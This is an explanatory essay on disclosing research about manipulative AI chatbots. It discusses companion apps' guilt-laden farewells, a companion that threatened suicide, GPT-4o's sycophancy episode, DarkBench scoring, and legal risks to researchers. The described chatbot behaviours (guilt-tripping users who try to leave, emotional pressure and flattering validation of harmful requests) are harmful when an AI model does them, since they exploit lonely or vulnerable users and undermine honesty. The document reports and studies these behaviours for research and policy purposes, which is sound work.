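# How to disclose research on manipulative AI behaviour: naming companies, publishing prompts and quoting conversations

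## What is manipulative chatbot behaviour, and what does a published finding about it reveal?

Companion apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, are chatbot products sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Some users type a goodbye before closing the app, and the reply is sometimes an appeal to guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") or a teaser about something they will miss by leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected such replies from real apps and then tested them on 1,161 people who had just spent fifteen minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After the most effective of the five manipulative replies, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger accounted for part of the difference, but enjoyment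 did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave.

Researchers who find something like this have to decide whether to name the app, warn the company, print their prompts in full rather than summarise them, and quote the conversations. No single agreed code covers these choices. Security researchers have a long-established routine for publishing dangerous findings, and much of the disagreement is about how far that routine suits a chatbot that makes people feel guilty.

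### Behaviour and intent

Manipulation here means influencing someone by exploiting emotion, bias or false belief in a way that bypasses or weakens their judgement. A chatbot can manipulate people who know it is software. Many participants in the goodbye experiment knew this and still answered politely, some with reassurance.

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users against their own interests or intentions. On a website it might be a pre-ticked box or a hard-to-find cancel button; in a chatbot it can be a sentence. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study of five popular companion apps, adopts a definition that applies "regardless of designer intent". *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, explains why intent is a poor test for this technology. A chatbot's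 output depends on its training data, the goals of later tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), safety filters and what the user typed, so a reply can be manipulative without anyone having chosen it.

This does not clear companies of responsibility. Joshi and colleagues also point out that platforms differ in how much of this behaviour they show, which suggests that design decisions matter, and that developers can tune a model to prolong conversations. But outside tests record a chatbot's outputs and seldom reveal why they occur. De Freitas and his co-authors found no manipulative farewells in Flourish, a wellbeing app, and took this as support for the view that a product's purpose shapes its behaviour. The result from one app cannot settle the questions they later list as unanswered: whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, from developers'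 prompts or as a by-product of tuning, and whether the designers know about it.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) goes further than its evidence when it concludes that AI companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Chen and Hiniker interviewed sixteen young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Interviews and screenshots can show that a companion held onto a user, but not that it was designed to. In the study's most alarming case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. The companion was a user-generated character, modelled on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. The platform hosted that character and may well bear responsibility for what it produced, but a headline saying that the company had programmed its bot to threaten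 suicide would be false. It is safer to report the output and how often it occurred, and to treat motive as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as a system prompt or an internal document.

### Which product, and whose?

The boundary of the category "companion app" is unclear. Six of Chen and Hiniker's sixteen participants had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the distinction between companion products and chatbots that people happen to use for company is not meaningful for policy. Other states still make this distinction. Washington's new law, as Mayer Brown (2026) quotes it, covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". According to Future of Privacy Forum's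 *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), California also defines the product by its capabilities, while Oregon uses a narrower test based on its behaviour.

"Provider" needs similar care because it can mean the company that develops a model or the company that offers a product built on one, often a different firm. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI problems, give the example of Claude, which people reach through Anthropic's website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A shop that puts a chatbot on its own site adds another party, the operator. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies that arrangement, in which the operator owns the system and the harm reaches the customer "through fluent advice". Developers train models to rank the operator's system prompt above the user's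 wishes. The same model may therefore behave well in one product and badly in another, and a finding that names only the model can lead readers to blame the wrong firm.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

People who report AI problems use four words that sound interchangeable. The definitions below paraphrase those of Longpre and colleagues, and the right-hand column applies them to the goodbye case.

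| Term | Meaning | The goodbye case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The app tends to answer farewells with guilt |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | The same tendency, seen as a risk to lonely or young users |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's word for software threats | A poor match, since no attacker need be involved |
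| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy | A particular user stays in a relationship out of fear for the bot |

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four. It requires neither malice nor harm, but the behaviour must breach a policy, and definitions differ on this point. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, a guilt-laden farewell is not a flaw if the company wanted it. The 2026 definition avoids this result by including implied policies, though someone still has to say what the implied policy is.

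Legislators have begun to define manipulative chatbot behaviour towards minors, but the standard for adults is still mostly under debate. Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a young user wants to end the chat, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Oregon bars messages that simulate emotional distress in the same situation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

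### What a publication can expose

The goodbye study is a useful example because it published nearly everything such a study can yield. It named six apps and gave the percentage of manipulative farewells for each, from 59% for PolyBuzz to zero for Flourish. These figures help regulators and let users choose an app with some knowledge of how it behaves. Companies with high scores could lose customers and reputation, deservedly if the measurement is sound. Their competitors benefit, and Flourish got free publicity. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that designers have used public shaming against dark patterns before.

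Readers who remember a company's name but not its score can also get the ranking wrong. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a news article on the study, introduces Chai and Replika early on as two of the firms examined. Chai's figure was 13.5% and Replika's 31%, both far below the two worst apps.

Published prompts are most useful to other researchers, who can repeat the test, and to providers that want to reproduce and fix the problem. A provider that cares only about its score can also use them to tune its product to pass that one test. Whether to publish the tactics is a harder question. De Freitas and colleagues sorted manipulative farewells into six types and offered the typology to product managers for auditing their own apps. They also measured how well five of the six worked and, in a further experiment with 1,137 people, how much backlash they caused.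 The tactic that held people longest did not differ significantly from a neutral goodbye on any of the risks to the company: users' intention to quit, bad word of mouth, perceived liability, or the feeling that the firm deserved a lawsuit. Regulators can learn from this that complaints will not reveal the worst tactic, but imitators can also learn which tactic to copy. De Freitas and colleagues recognised this problem and called subtle tactics "especially tempting for firms".

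Quoting a real conversation helps the researcher, because readers believe it more readily than a percentage, and it may also help future users. The person quoted gains little and risks being recognised. De Freitas and colleagues withheld the full chat transcripts, citing restrictions from their ethics board. Yet they quoted several Reddit comments by study participants word for word, including one about abuse by former partners, and printed a link to the thread. Chen and Hiniker let participants choose which screenshots to share, anonymised both sides of the conversation and did not quote sexually explicit passages.

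### How security researchers disclose

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected provider privately first, then publishing after a fix or an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. One quick example from late 2025 involved React, a free software library used by a great many websites. On 29 November, Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta, through its reward scheme for security reports, that an outsider could run code on servers using one part of React without logging in. Meta's security staff confirmed the problem the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies to protect sites in the meantime. On 3 December the team released the fix with a public advisory, React (2025), which gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10.0. The team told users to upgrade immediately and held back further technical detail until the fix had spread.

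The embargo lasted four days. Davidson (2025) reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that working attack code began to circulate about 30 hours after the advisory. If the details had come out on 29 November, attackers would have had them before any site could install a fix.

Most cases take longer. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between researchers and companies. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, which it published, describes an ideal version in which the two sides exchange drafts and publish on the same day. When the centre itself handles a case, it plans by default to publish 45 days after first trying to reach the company. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the purpose as "reducing adversary advantage" while the vulnerability remains unfixed. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) predicted that this approach would clash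 with machine-learning researchers' habit of posting results online at once.

### Where manipulation departs from the model

React's users could protect themselves by installing a numbered version, but a manipulative tendency may have no such remedy. Cattell and colleagues observe that repairing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that there is no clear line between a model's exploited and unexploited states. People expect some bad outputs from any model, so one guilt trip proves little, and researchers have to report how often the behaviour occurs. Many companies also update their models without telling users the version, so outsiders cannot check whether a fix has worked. Joshi and colleagues add that dark patterns may persist even after a company tries to remove them. The fix could still be quick if the behaviour comes from a system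 prompt or one character's description, which an employee could rewrite in an afternoon. The researcher usually cannot tell which case it is, and so has no good basis for proposing how long an embargo should last.

The provider's interests differ too. A software company may be slow to respond to a security hole or embarrassed by it, but it rarely earns money from it. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer sessions. Rauh and colleagues found substantial dark patterns aimed at spending and engagement in all five apps they examined. A private warning to such a company might tell it nothing new and give it time to prepare a rebuttal. Providers do face some commercial pressure to change. In the backlash experiment, clingy and coercive farewells made people more willing to quit the app and more likely to think the company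 deserved a lawsuit, which gives a provider a reason to remove the crude tactics but keep the subtle one.

The strongest objection to an embargo is that people keep using the app while it lasts. Silence protected React's users because attackers did not yet know where to look. A companion app's users meet the manipulative behaviour every time they try to leave, with no attacker involved, and an embargo withholds the one warning that might help them. Under CERT/CC's guidance, evidence of active exploitation is a strong reason to publish sooner. By analogy, a chatbot that manipulates people in ordinary use is under active exploitation from the day of its release. The analogy is weaker for behaviour that appears only in response to a specially crafted prompt. The security routine fits that case much better, because secrecy keeps useful information from an adversary.

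## Does naming companies change what they do?

The plainest argument for naming the product or provider in a published finding is that a warning about a manipulative app helps people only if they can tell whether they use it. Regulators need the name too. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on Meta chatbots that posed as licensed therapists and made up their qualifications. Senators then wrote to Meta and consumer groups complained, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. The outlet was describing the effect of its own journalism, but the senators did need to know which company to write to. To repeat a test, other researchers need to know the product, and preferably the version and date. A company whose score is public also has a reason to improve it, particularly if it expects someone to measure again.

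The benefit to users is less certain. Someone attached to an AI companion can't switch to another as easily as they might change browsers. Fixes can also harm users. After Replika made its chatbots less romantic in 2023, users who had become attached suffered mental health crises, according to 404 Media. Providers therefore have reason to make changes gradually and with notice, but this risk hardly justifies researchers keeping quiet.

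Most arguments against naming companies concern errors and side effects. A result from a few dozen conversations may be due to chance or to a setting the researchers chose badly, and a later correction rarely reaches as many people as the headline. A company under public attack may hand the matter to lawyers and press officers instead of engineers. It can also close the researchers' accounts or refuse them data, unless it has promised a safe harbour for good-faith testing.

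Naming companies also spreads blame unevenly, because researchers tend to pick products that are popular, free to try and available in English. A product that nobody tests keeps its reputation. PolyBuzz did worst of the six apps in the goodbye study, but nobody knows how it compares with the many apps that De Freitas and colleagues didn't test.

### Gender Shades and the companies it left out

The best-known evidence on naming companies comes from facial analysis. Gender Shades, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in February 2018, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named the companies that made them, which were Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (which sells its product as Face++). The test used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and the products made far more mistakes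 on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through newer versions of the companies' products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
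|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | No measurement | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | No measurement | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's error on darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to what IBM's and Megvii's had been before they were named. This illustrates the complaint about uneven blame, because for most of 2018 the public knew about the failings of three companies but not that Amazon, a much larger company, was selling a product that was about as bad.

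The table has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos because nobody measured them on these portraits that year. They can't serve as a control group, since we don't know how much they improved without being named. If Amazon's error had fallen from 45% to 31%, the table would look the same. The named companies were also not chosen at random, five companies is a very small sample, and Microsoft or IBM may already have had an upgrade under way.

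Even if the audit caused the improvement, naming the companies was only part of the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the companies their results before publication, so private notice and public embarrassment came almost together, and the press coverage was unusually heavy. The companies also knew which benchmark had exposed their errors and may have tuned their products to it.

The case of Amazon and Kairos gives some support for naming. Gender Shades had publicly reported that products of this type failed on darker-skinned women, but it did not name these two companies, and months later their products still had the problem. Knowing about the general problem does not seem to have been enough to make them fix it, so an anonymised report may not prompt a whole industry to act.

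Later events are harder to interpret. Amazon publicly disputed the method after the 2019 paper named it. It suspended police use of its facial recognition product in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and in the same week that IBM and Microsoft announced restrictions. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) repeated an admission from their original abstract: "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits". No comparable study seems to have re-measured companion apps after research on manipulation named them.

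Naming companies may have a weaker effect on companion apps than on facial analysis software. No company profits from misreading a customer's face, and fixing the error made the product easier to sell. Companion apps profit from long sessions, so a provider would have a financial reason to change only if bad publicity cost it more than shorter sessions would.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI acted much faster in April 2025, though no researcher had published an audit. An update had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user who pretended to have an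 eating disorder asked for affirmations and received them, according to a DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the withdrawal was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). The company published a first explanation the same day and a longer one on 2 May.

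The reason for the withdrawal is less clear than the cause of the behaviour. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It ended by thanking "everyone who's spoken up about this", but didn't say outright that the complaints had prompted the withdrawal. In its longer account, OpenAI described spending a weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) places the withdrawal after "widespread reports" of the problem. Public complaints very probably hastened the withdrawal, though OpenAI's own monitoring might have led to the same decision a few days later.

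Before the launch, some of OpenAI's testers warned that the model felt "off", but the company went ahead because A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, had gone well. Public complaints then helped to end behaviour that users' thumbs-up ratings had helped to create. Measures of what users like in the moment can mislead a company, and a public argument about a named product gives it information that those measures don't.

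Other providers may not act within three days, as OpenAI did. OpenAI had the previous version ready to restore. It had not wanted the behaviour, or at least not that much of it, and could call the update a mistake without giving up a source of income. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, any of whom could check the claim in a minute. If a small companion app has guilt-tripped users who say goodbye ever since it launched, it has no earlier version without that behaviour to restore, and far fewer users could check the claim.

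### Naming every product, none, or only the pattern

If researchers name companies, the most defensible choice is usually to name every product tested and include the good results as well as the bad. The goodbye study did this, as did the companion-app audit by Rauh and colleagues and DarkBench, a benchmark that scores language models on dark patterns. Good results, such as Flourish's, show that an app can let people leave. Without a full list, readers cannot tell whether a named offender was the only product tested or the worst of twenty.

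A study that names every product needs results reliable enough to compare them. When products are listed with percentages, readers will rank them, even those whose scores differ by less than the margin of error.

Some researchers write "Model A" and "Model B" instead of naming the systems they tested. This is reasonable in a pilot study meant to find out whether a test works, or when the sample is too small to judge one company fairly. A provider may also supply internal data only on condition that nobody names it. But without names, users cannot use the results to choose between products, regulators do not know which company to question, and the company feels no pressure to change. Other researchers cannot check the results unless they are told the names privately. Companies that did well also come under suspicion, because readers cannot tell which company did worst.

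Anonymity is also easy to break. A handful of companies lead the market for general-purpose chatbots, and if the methods section lists the products tested, readers can narrow each letter down to four or five. A release date, a price, an unusual feature, a screenshot showing the provider's button shapes, or a quoted refusal in a familiar style can then identify the product. If the researchers publish their prompts, anyone can send them to the likely candidates and compare the answers. A company that scored well may announce which letter it was. There are more candidates among companion apps, but a single quoted character name can give the product away.

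Replacing a company's name with a letter may be worse than naming it if readers can guess which company is meant. Its reputation suffers without a clear statement that it can answer, and readers who guess wrongly blame another company. The letter may not protect the researchers legally either, because in American and English defamation law a statement need not name the claimant if reasonable readers would understand that it refers to them. Researchers could ask a few colleagues who know the products to read the draft and guess the companies. If most of them guess correctly, the letters serve no purpose.

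The remaining option is to classify the behaviour without scoring companies, as Joshi and colleagues did in a May 2026 report. They gathered dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots and worked out how each might appear in conversation. They grouped the resulting 37 patterns under five headings: exploitation of data and memory, misleading information, loss of autonomy for the sake of engagement, false emotional connection, and coercive selling. This method can establish that a pattern is possible and worth looking for, but not which product uses it most.

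Joshi and colleagues name real products to illustrate many of the patterns, drawing on published cases and their own trial conversations. When asked to keep a secret, Meta AI promised not to tell anyone. Replika described itself on download as "a companion that truly cares". ChatGPT and Claude responded to questions about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, which the report classifies as "Privacy Zuckering", a pattern of drawing out more personal information than people meant to give. Joshi and colleagues explain in a footnote that the examples are indicative and not reproducible, because chatbots' answers vary.

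Much depends on that footnote. The report gives Meta AI's answer about the secret but not what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini replied to the same request, so Meta alone illustrates a habit that its competitors may share. The furniture example has another weakness, since anyone advising on furniture would ask how big the room is, and Joshi and colleagues concede that such questions can be helpful. In another example, ChatGPT offers to interpret a medical report. They fairly record that it also suggested leaving out the user's name and ID number, but a reader who sees only the picture and its label may miss this.

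The press coverage focused on the named products. 404 Media put ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika in its subheading and repeated the Meta AI exchange almost in full. It also described the companion app Cute AI, which gives users who try to leave two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The article correctly presented the study as a taxonomy and not a ranking, but it left out the warning in the footnote. Luria, who co-wrote the report, told the outlet that dark patterns "shape users' interactions with all the major AI chatbot interfaces". That may well be true, but a literature review with illustrations cannot establish how common the behaviour is.

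Leaving out a ranking does not keep companies out of the headlines. Researchers who want attention to stay on the pattern of behaviour could use invented dialogue and label it as invented. Those who prefer real examples could show how every product answered the same request and put the caveat in the caption, where a journalist copying the picture will see it.

### What naming can cost the researchers

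The clearest lawsuit of this kind is the one that Twitter's owner, now called X Corp., brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes research on online harms. In February 2023, CCDH reported that ten reinstated Twitter accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X Corp. sued on 31 July 2023, alleging that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications. It put its losses at tens of millions of dollars.

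X sued over how CCDH had obtained its data, not for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue. CCDH had scraped posts (collected them with an automated tool), which X's terms of service forbade. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another nonprofit's login to Brandwatch, an analytics company with licensed access to X's data. Judge Breyer dismissed the claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* on 25 March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which allows courts to throw out weak claims early when they target speech on a public issue. X wanted "to have it both ways", according to a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*, by seeking damages for harm to its reputation without having to plead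 defamation.

X appealed, and its lawyers complained that the judge had turned "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation claim that X never made (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). The argument is not frivolous, since critics who accept a contract are bound by it, and accurate findings do not excuse a breach. Civil-liberties groups object to the remedy, arguing that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism and collect damages for reputational harm alone (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute urged the appeal court to uphold the dismissal (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2024).

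The appeal judges heard the case in autumn 2026, apparently on 30 September, and seemed unconvinced by X. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet. CCDH has won so far, but has been a defendant for more than three years.

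X based its case on accounts, logins and terms of service, so checking the numbers is not enough preparation for chatbot researchers who plan to name a company. Before they publish the name, they also need to be able to show how they obtained every conversation and with whose permission.

Protection also depends on where the company sues, because California's anti-SLAPP law does little to help a researcher who has to defend a report in Dublin. X has brought defamation claims against Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, in several places. It had pursued them for 15 months before Media Matters asked for a single court in San Francisco to hear them all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the appeal court found this too late and,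 on 19 December 2025, lifted an order that had blocked X's case in Ireland.

Some of the pressure now comes from government. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, sued to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 8 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, but said Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", according to *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), a post on CCDH's website. CCDH has asked the judge to extend the order that protects Ahmed in the meantime. CCDH recently reported that Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days. But the part of the ruling quoted in the post gives the government's grounds as Ahmed's "lobbying and advocacy efforts", so the case does not show that testing a chatbot can get someone deported.

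A judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy against "censorship", finding that a research coalition was likely to prove that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected views and for work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. Until the courts settle challenges like this one, a research team in the United States has to consider its members' immigration status when it decides whose names go on a report that criticises a powerful company.

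## What makes a named comparison of products fair?

Researchers who publish a score next to each product's name need to know which differences are real. The DarkBench benchmark and the audit of six companion apps that accompanied the goodbye experiment, both from 2025, are useful examples because they include enough detail for outsiders to find the weak points.

### How DarkBench produced its scores

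*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six kinds of behaviour. Brand bias means favouring the developer's own products. User retention means fostering a sense of friendship with the user, and anthropomorphisation means answering as if the chatbot were a person. Sycophancy here means bending the truth to suit what the user already believes. Sneaking means changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted rephrased or summarised. Harmful generation means giving answers that could hurt someone, such as an essay praising starvation diets.

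The researchers wrote some prompts for each category by hand, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results. They released the resulting 660 prompts. Each model answered each prompt once at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely wording and so give much the same answer if asked again. Three language models acting as judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then assessed whether each of the 9,240 answers showed the behaviour under study.

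The reported average across models and categories was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, 61%. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. Newer models have since superseded all 14 models tested, so these scores are not a sound basis for choosing a chatbot today.

The 48% figure is the share of test conversations that contained a dark pattern, and it doesn't estimate how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues wrote adversarial prompts to bring the behaviour out, and described the resulting tendency as "expected behavior". In one retention prompt, a user asks the chatbot for a friendly talk every day. Llama 3 70B agreed enthusiastically, while Claude 3 Opus thanked the user but declined to commit to daily conversations. The contrast is interesting, but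 the user had asked for company, and a warm reply to that request is very different from making a user feel guilty for leaving.

### When is one score really higher than another?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30%, Claude 3 Opus 33% and GPT-4 49%. With a different set of 660 prompts of the same kind, all three figures would have come out slightly differently, and this variation is the sampling error. For the difference between 30% and 33%, the usual margin at 95% confidence is:

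1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 660 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 660) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

If two models had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap larger than the margin of error about one time in twenty. The 3-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus is well within that margin, so it isn't good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less manipulative. The 19-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 is far outside it.

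This calculation treats the 660 prompts as independent. A language model produced many of them as variations on the same few examples, and near-copies add little new information, so the true margin may be wider. But every model answered the same prompts, so researchers can compare two models prompt by prompt, which usually narrows the margin. Five points is therefore a rough guide, and it doesn't cover how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, because each model answered each prompt only once.

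The margin of error is much wider for a single category. If the six categories are equal in size, each has 110 prompts, and a difference of up to 13 points between two models could be due to chance. A headline about which company's model is the most sycophantic would often be based on a smaller difference.

The average also weights every category equally, which can change how the products rank. GPT-4o scored 55% overall and Gemini 1.5 Flash 53%. One could reasonably leave out harmful generation, since a user who asks for a misleading essay and gets one has not been manipulated. Without that category, GPT-4o falls to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Flash rises to 57%. Neither set of weights is wrong, so a company that came out worse under the published weights would have a fair complaint if Kran and colleagues had not also published the category scores.

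### The choice of judge

Finally, the formula assumes that the judge is accurate. Kran and colleagues published separate results for each judge in an appendix, and those results differ a great deal.

| Judge model | Average of all 14 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Agreement with human raters, overall | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 16% | 30% | 44% | 0.75 | Brand bias, 0.49 |
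| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 25% | 42% | 54% | 0.70 | Sycophancy, 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 49% | 61% | 0.71 | Sneaking, 0.42 |

The headline scores are identical to those of the GPT-4o judge alone. The headline figure is 48%, but the average of the three judges is 41%. A reader who learns that three models did the judging would naturally mistake the 48% for a combined figure. Changing the judge moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 14 points, nearly three times the sampling error.

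The agreement figures in the table are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Three human raters labelled a sample of 1,680 answers for this check. All the judges agreed closely with them on harmful generation, where kappa was at least 0.90, and much less on brand bias and sneaking. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that the low values indicate poor agreement, but argue that the summary statistics "remain consistent". The percentages that newspapers print do not, though the order of the models broadly does.

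The published agreement figures allow an estimate of how often the human raters said "yes". For every 100 cases in which they labelled an answer as showing a pattern, GPT-4o did the same in 96. The cases that both labelled "yes" were 71% of those that either did, so GPT-4o must have added about 35 that the humans had not flagged. With the 4 it missed, that makes 39 disagreements. The two disagreed in 14% of all cases, so the total is about 280, and the humans said "yes" in roughly 36% of them. The same calculation with the other two judges' figures gives 34% and 35%. On this estimate, the headline figure of 48% is about 13 points higher than the human raters' figure, and the Claude judge's 32% is closer to it.

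A company may also object that a competitor's model did the judging. The three judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which had models in the test, while Meta and Mistral had no judge of their own. Kran and colleagues checked whether each judge favoured its own family and found some possible cases. On brand bias, for instance, the Gemini judge gave Google's models milder ratings than the other two judges did. But favouritism can't explain the main result, because the four Claude models had the four lowest scores under every judge, including OpenAI's and Google's. That ordering is the study's most reliable finding, and a fair summary would lead with it and treat the percentages as rough. Using a judge from a company outside the test would avoid the objection, as would using human raters for the categories where the judges do badly.

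### Claims about what a company intended

Kran and colleagues write in their abstract that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Their evidence is the brand-bias category, in which GPT-4 scored 64% and Mistral 7B scored 1%. When a user asked about the best chatbot, Llama 3 70B singled out Meta's own Llama, while Claude 3 Opus put OpenAI's GPT-4 first and Anthropic's models after it.

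Meta might have trained Llama to promote itself. The self-promotion might also be a side effect of training the model to know its own name and maker, or of training data that held a lot of praise for Llama. All three would produce the same answer, so readers can't infer the cause from the answer alone. Without internal documents, a claim about design would need support from an experiment that changed the suspected cause and measured whether the bias changed too.

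Kran and colleagues also tested the models directly, without the private system prompts that companies add in their chatbots, and they list this as a limitation. GPT-4's score may therefore be higher or lower than the score ChatGPT would have received when it ran on GPT-4.

Favourable claims need the same caution. Kran and colleagues call Claude 3 "the safest model family for users to interact with", and they treat Anthropic's low scores as confirmation of its public emphasis on safety. The scores show only that these models behaved less manipulatively than their competitors on the prompts tested. If Anthropic quoted the broader claim in an advertisement, its competitors would have good grounds to protest.

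Intent is easier to establish for some features than for others. Rauh and colleagues define dark patterns without reference to intent, yet their abstract describes patterns "aimed at increasing monetisation and user engagement". They studied interfaces, where such wording can be justified. In HiWaifu, a companion app, a pop-up suggests similar characters every time a user closes a chat. Somebody had to program that pop-up and decide when it would appear, so "aimed at" describes it fairly. The phrase would be much less fair for a sentence generated by a language model, such as those Chen and Hiniker collected.

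De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a company that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" the moment when a user says goodbye. This profit motive is a good reason to examine such apps, but it doesn't show which companies acted on it.

### The audit of companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a person chatting with an AI companion and told it to write short, natural messages and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as a remark that it was time to log off, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, collecting 1,200 replies. They started each conversation with a new account or a fresh chat so that an app's memory of one test could not affect the next.

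Two of the authors then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% presented the chatbot as hurt or abandoned, 20% pressed the user to answer a question, 16% hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, 13% described physically holding the user back or refusing permission to go, and 3% carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

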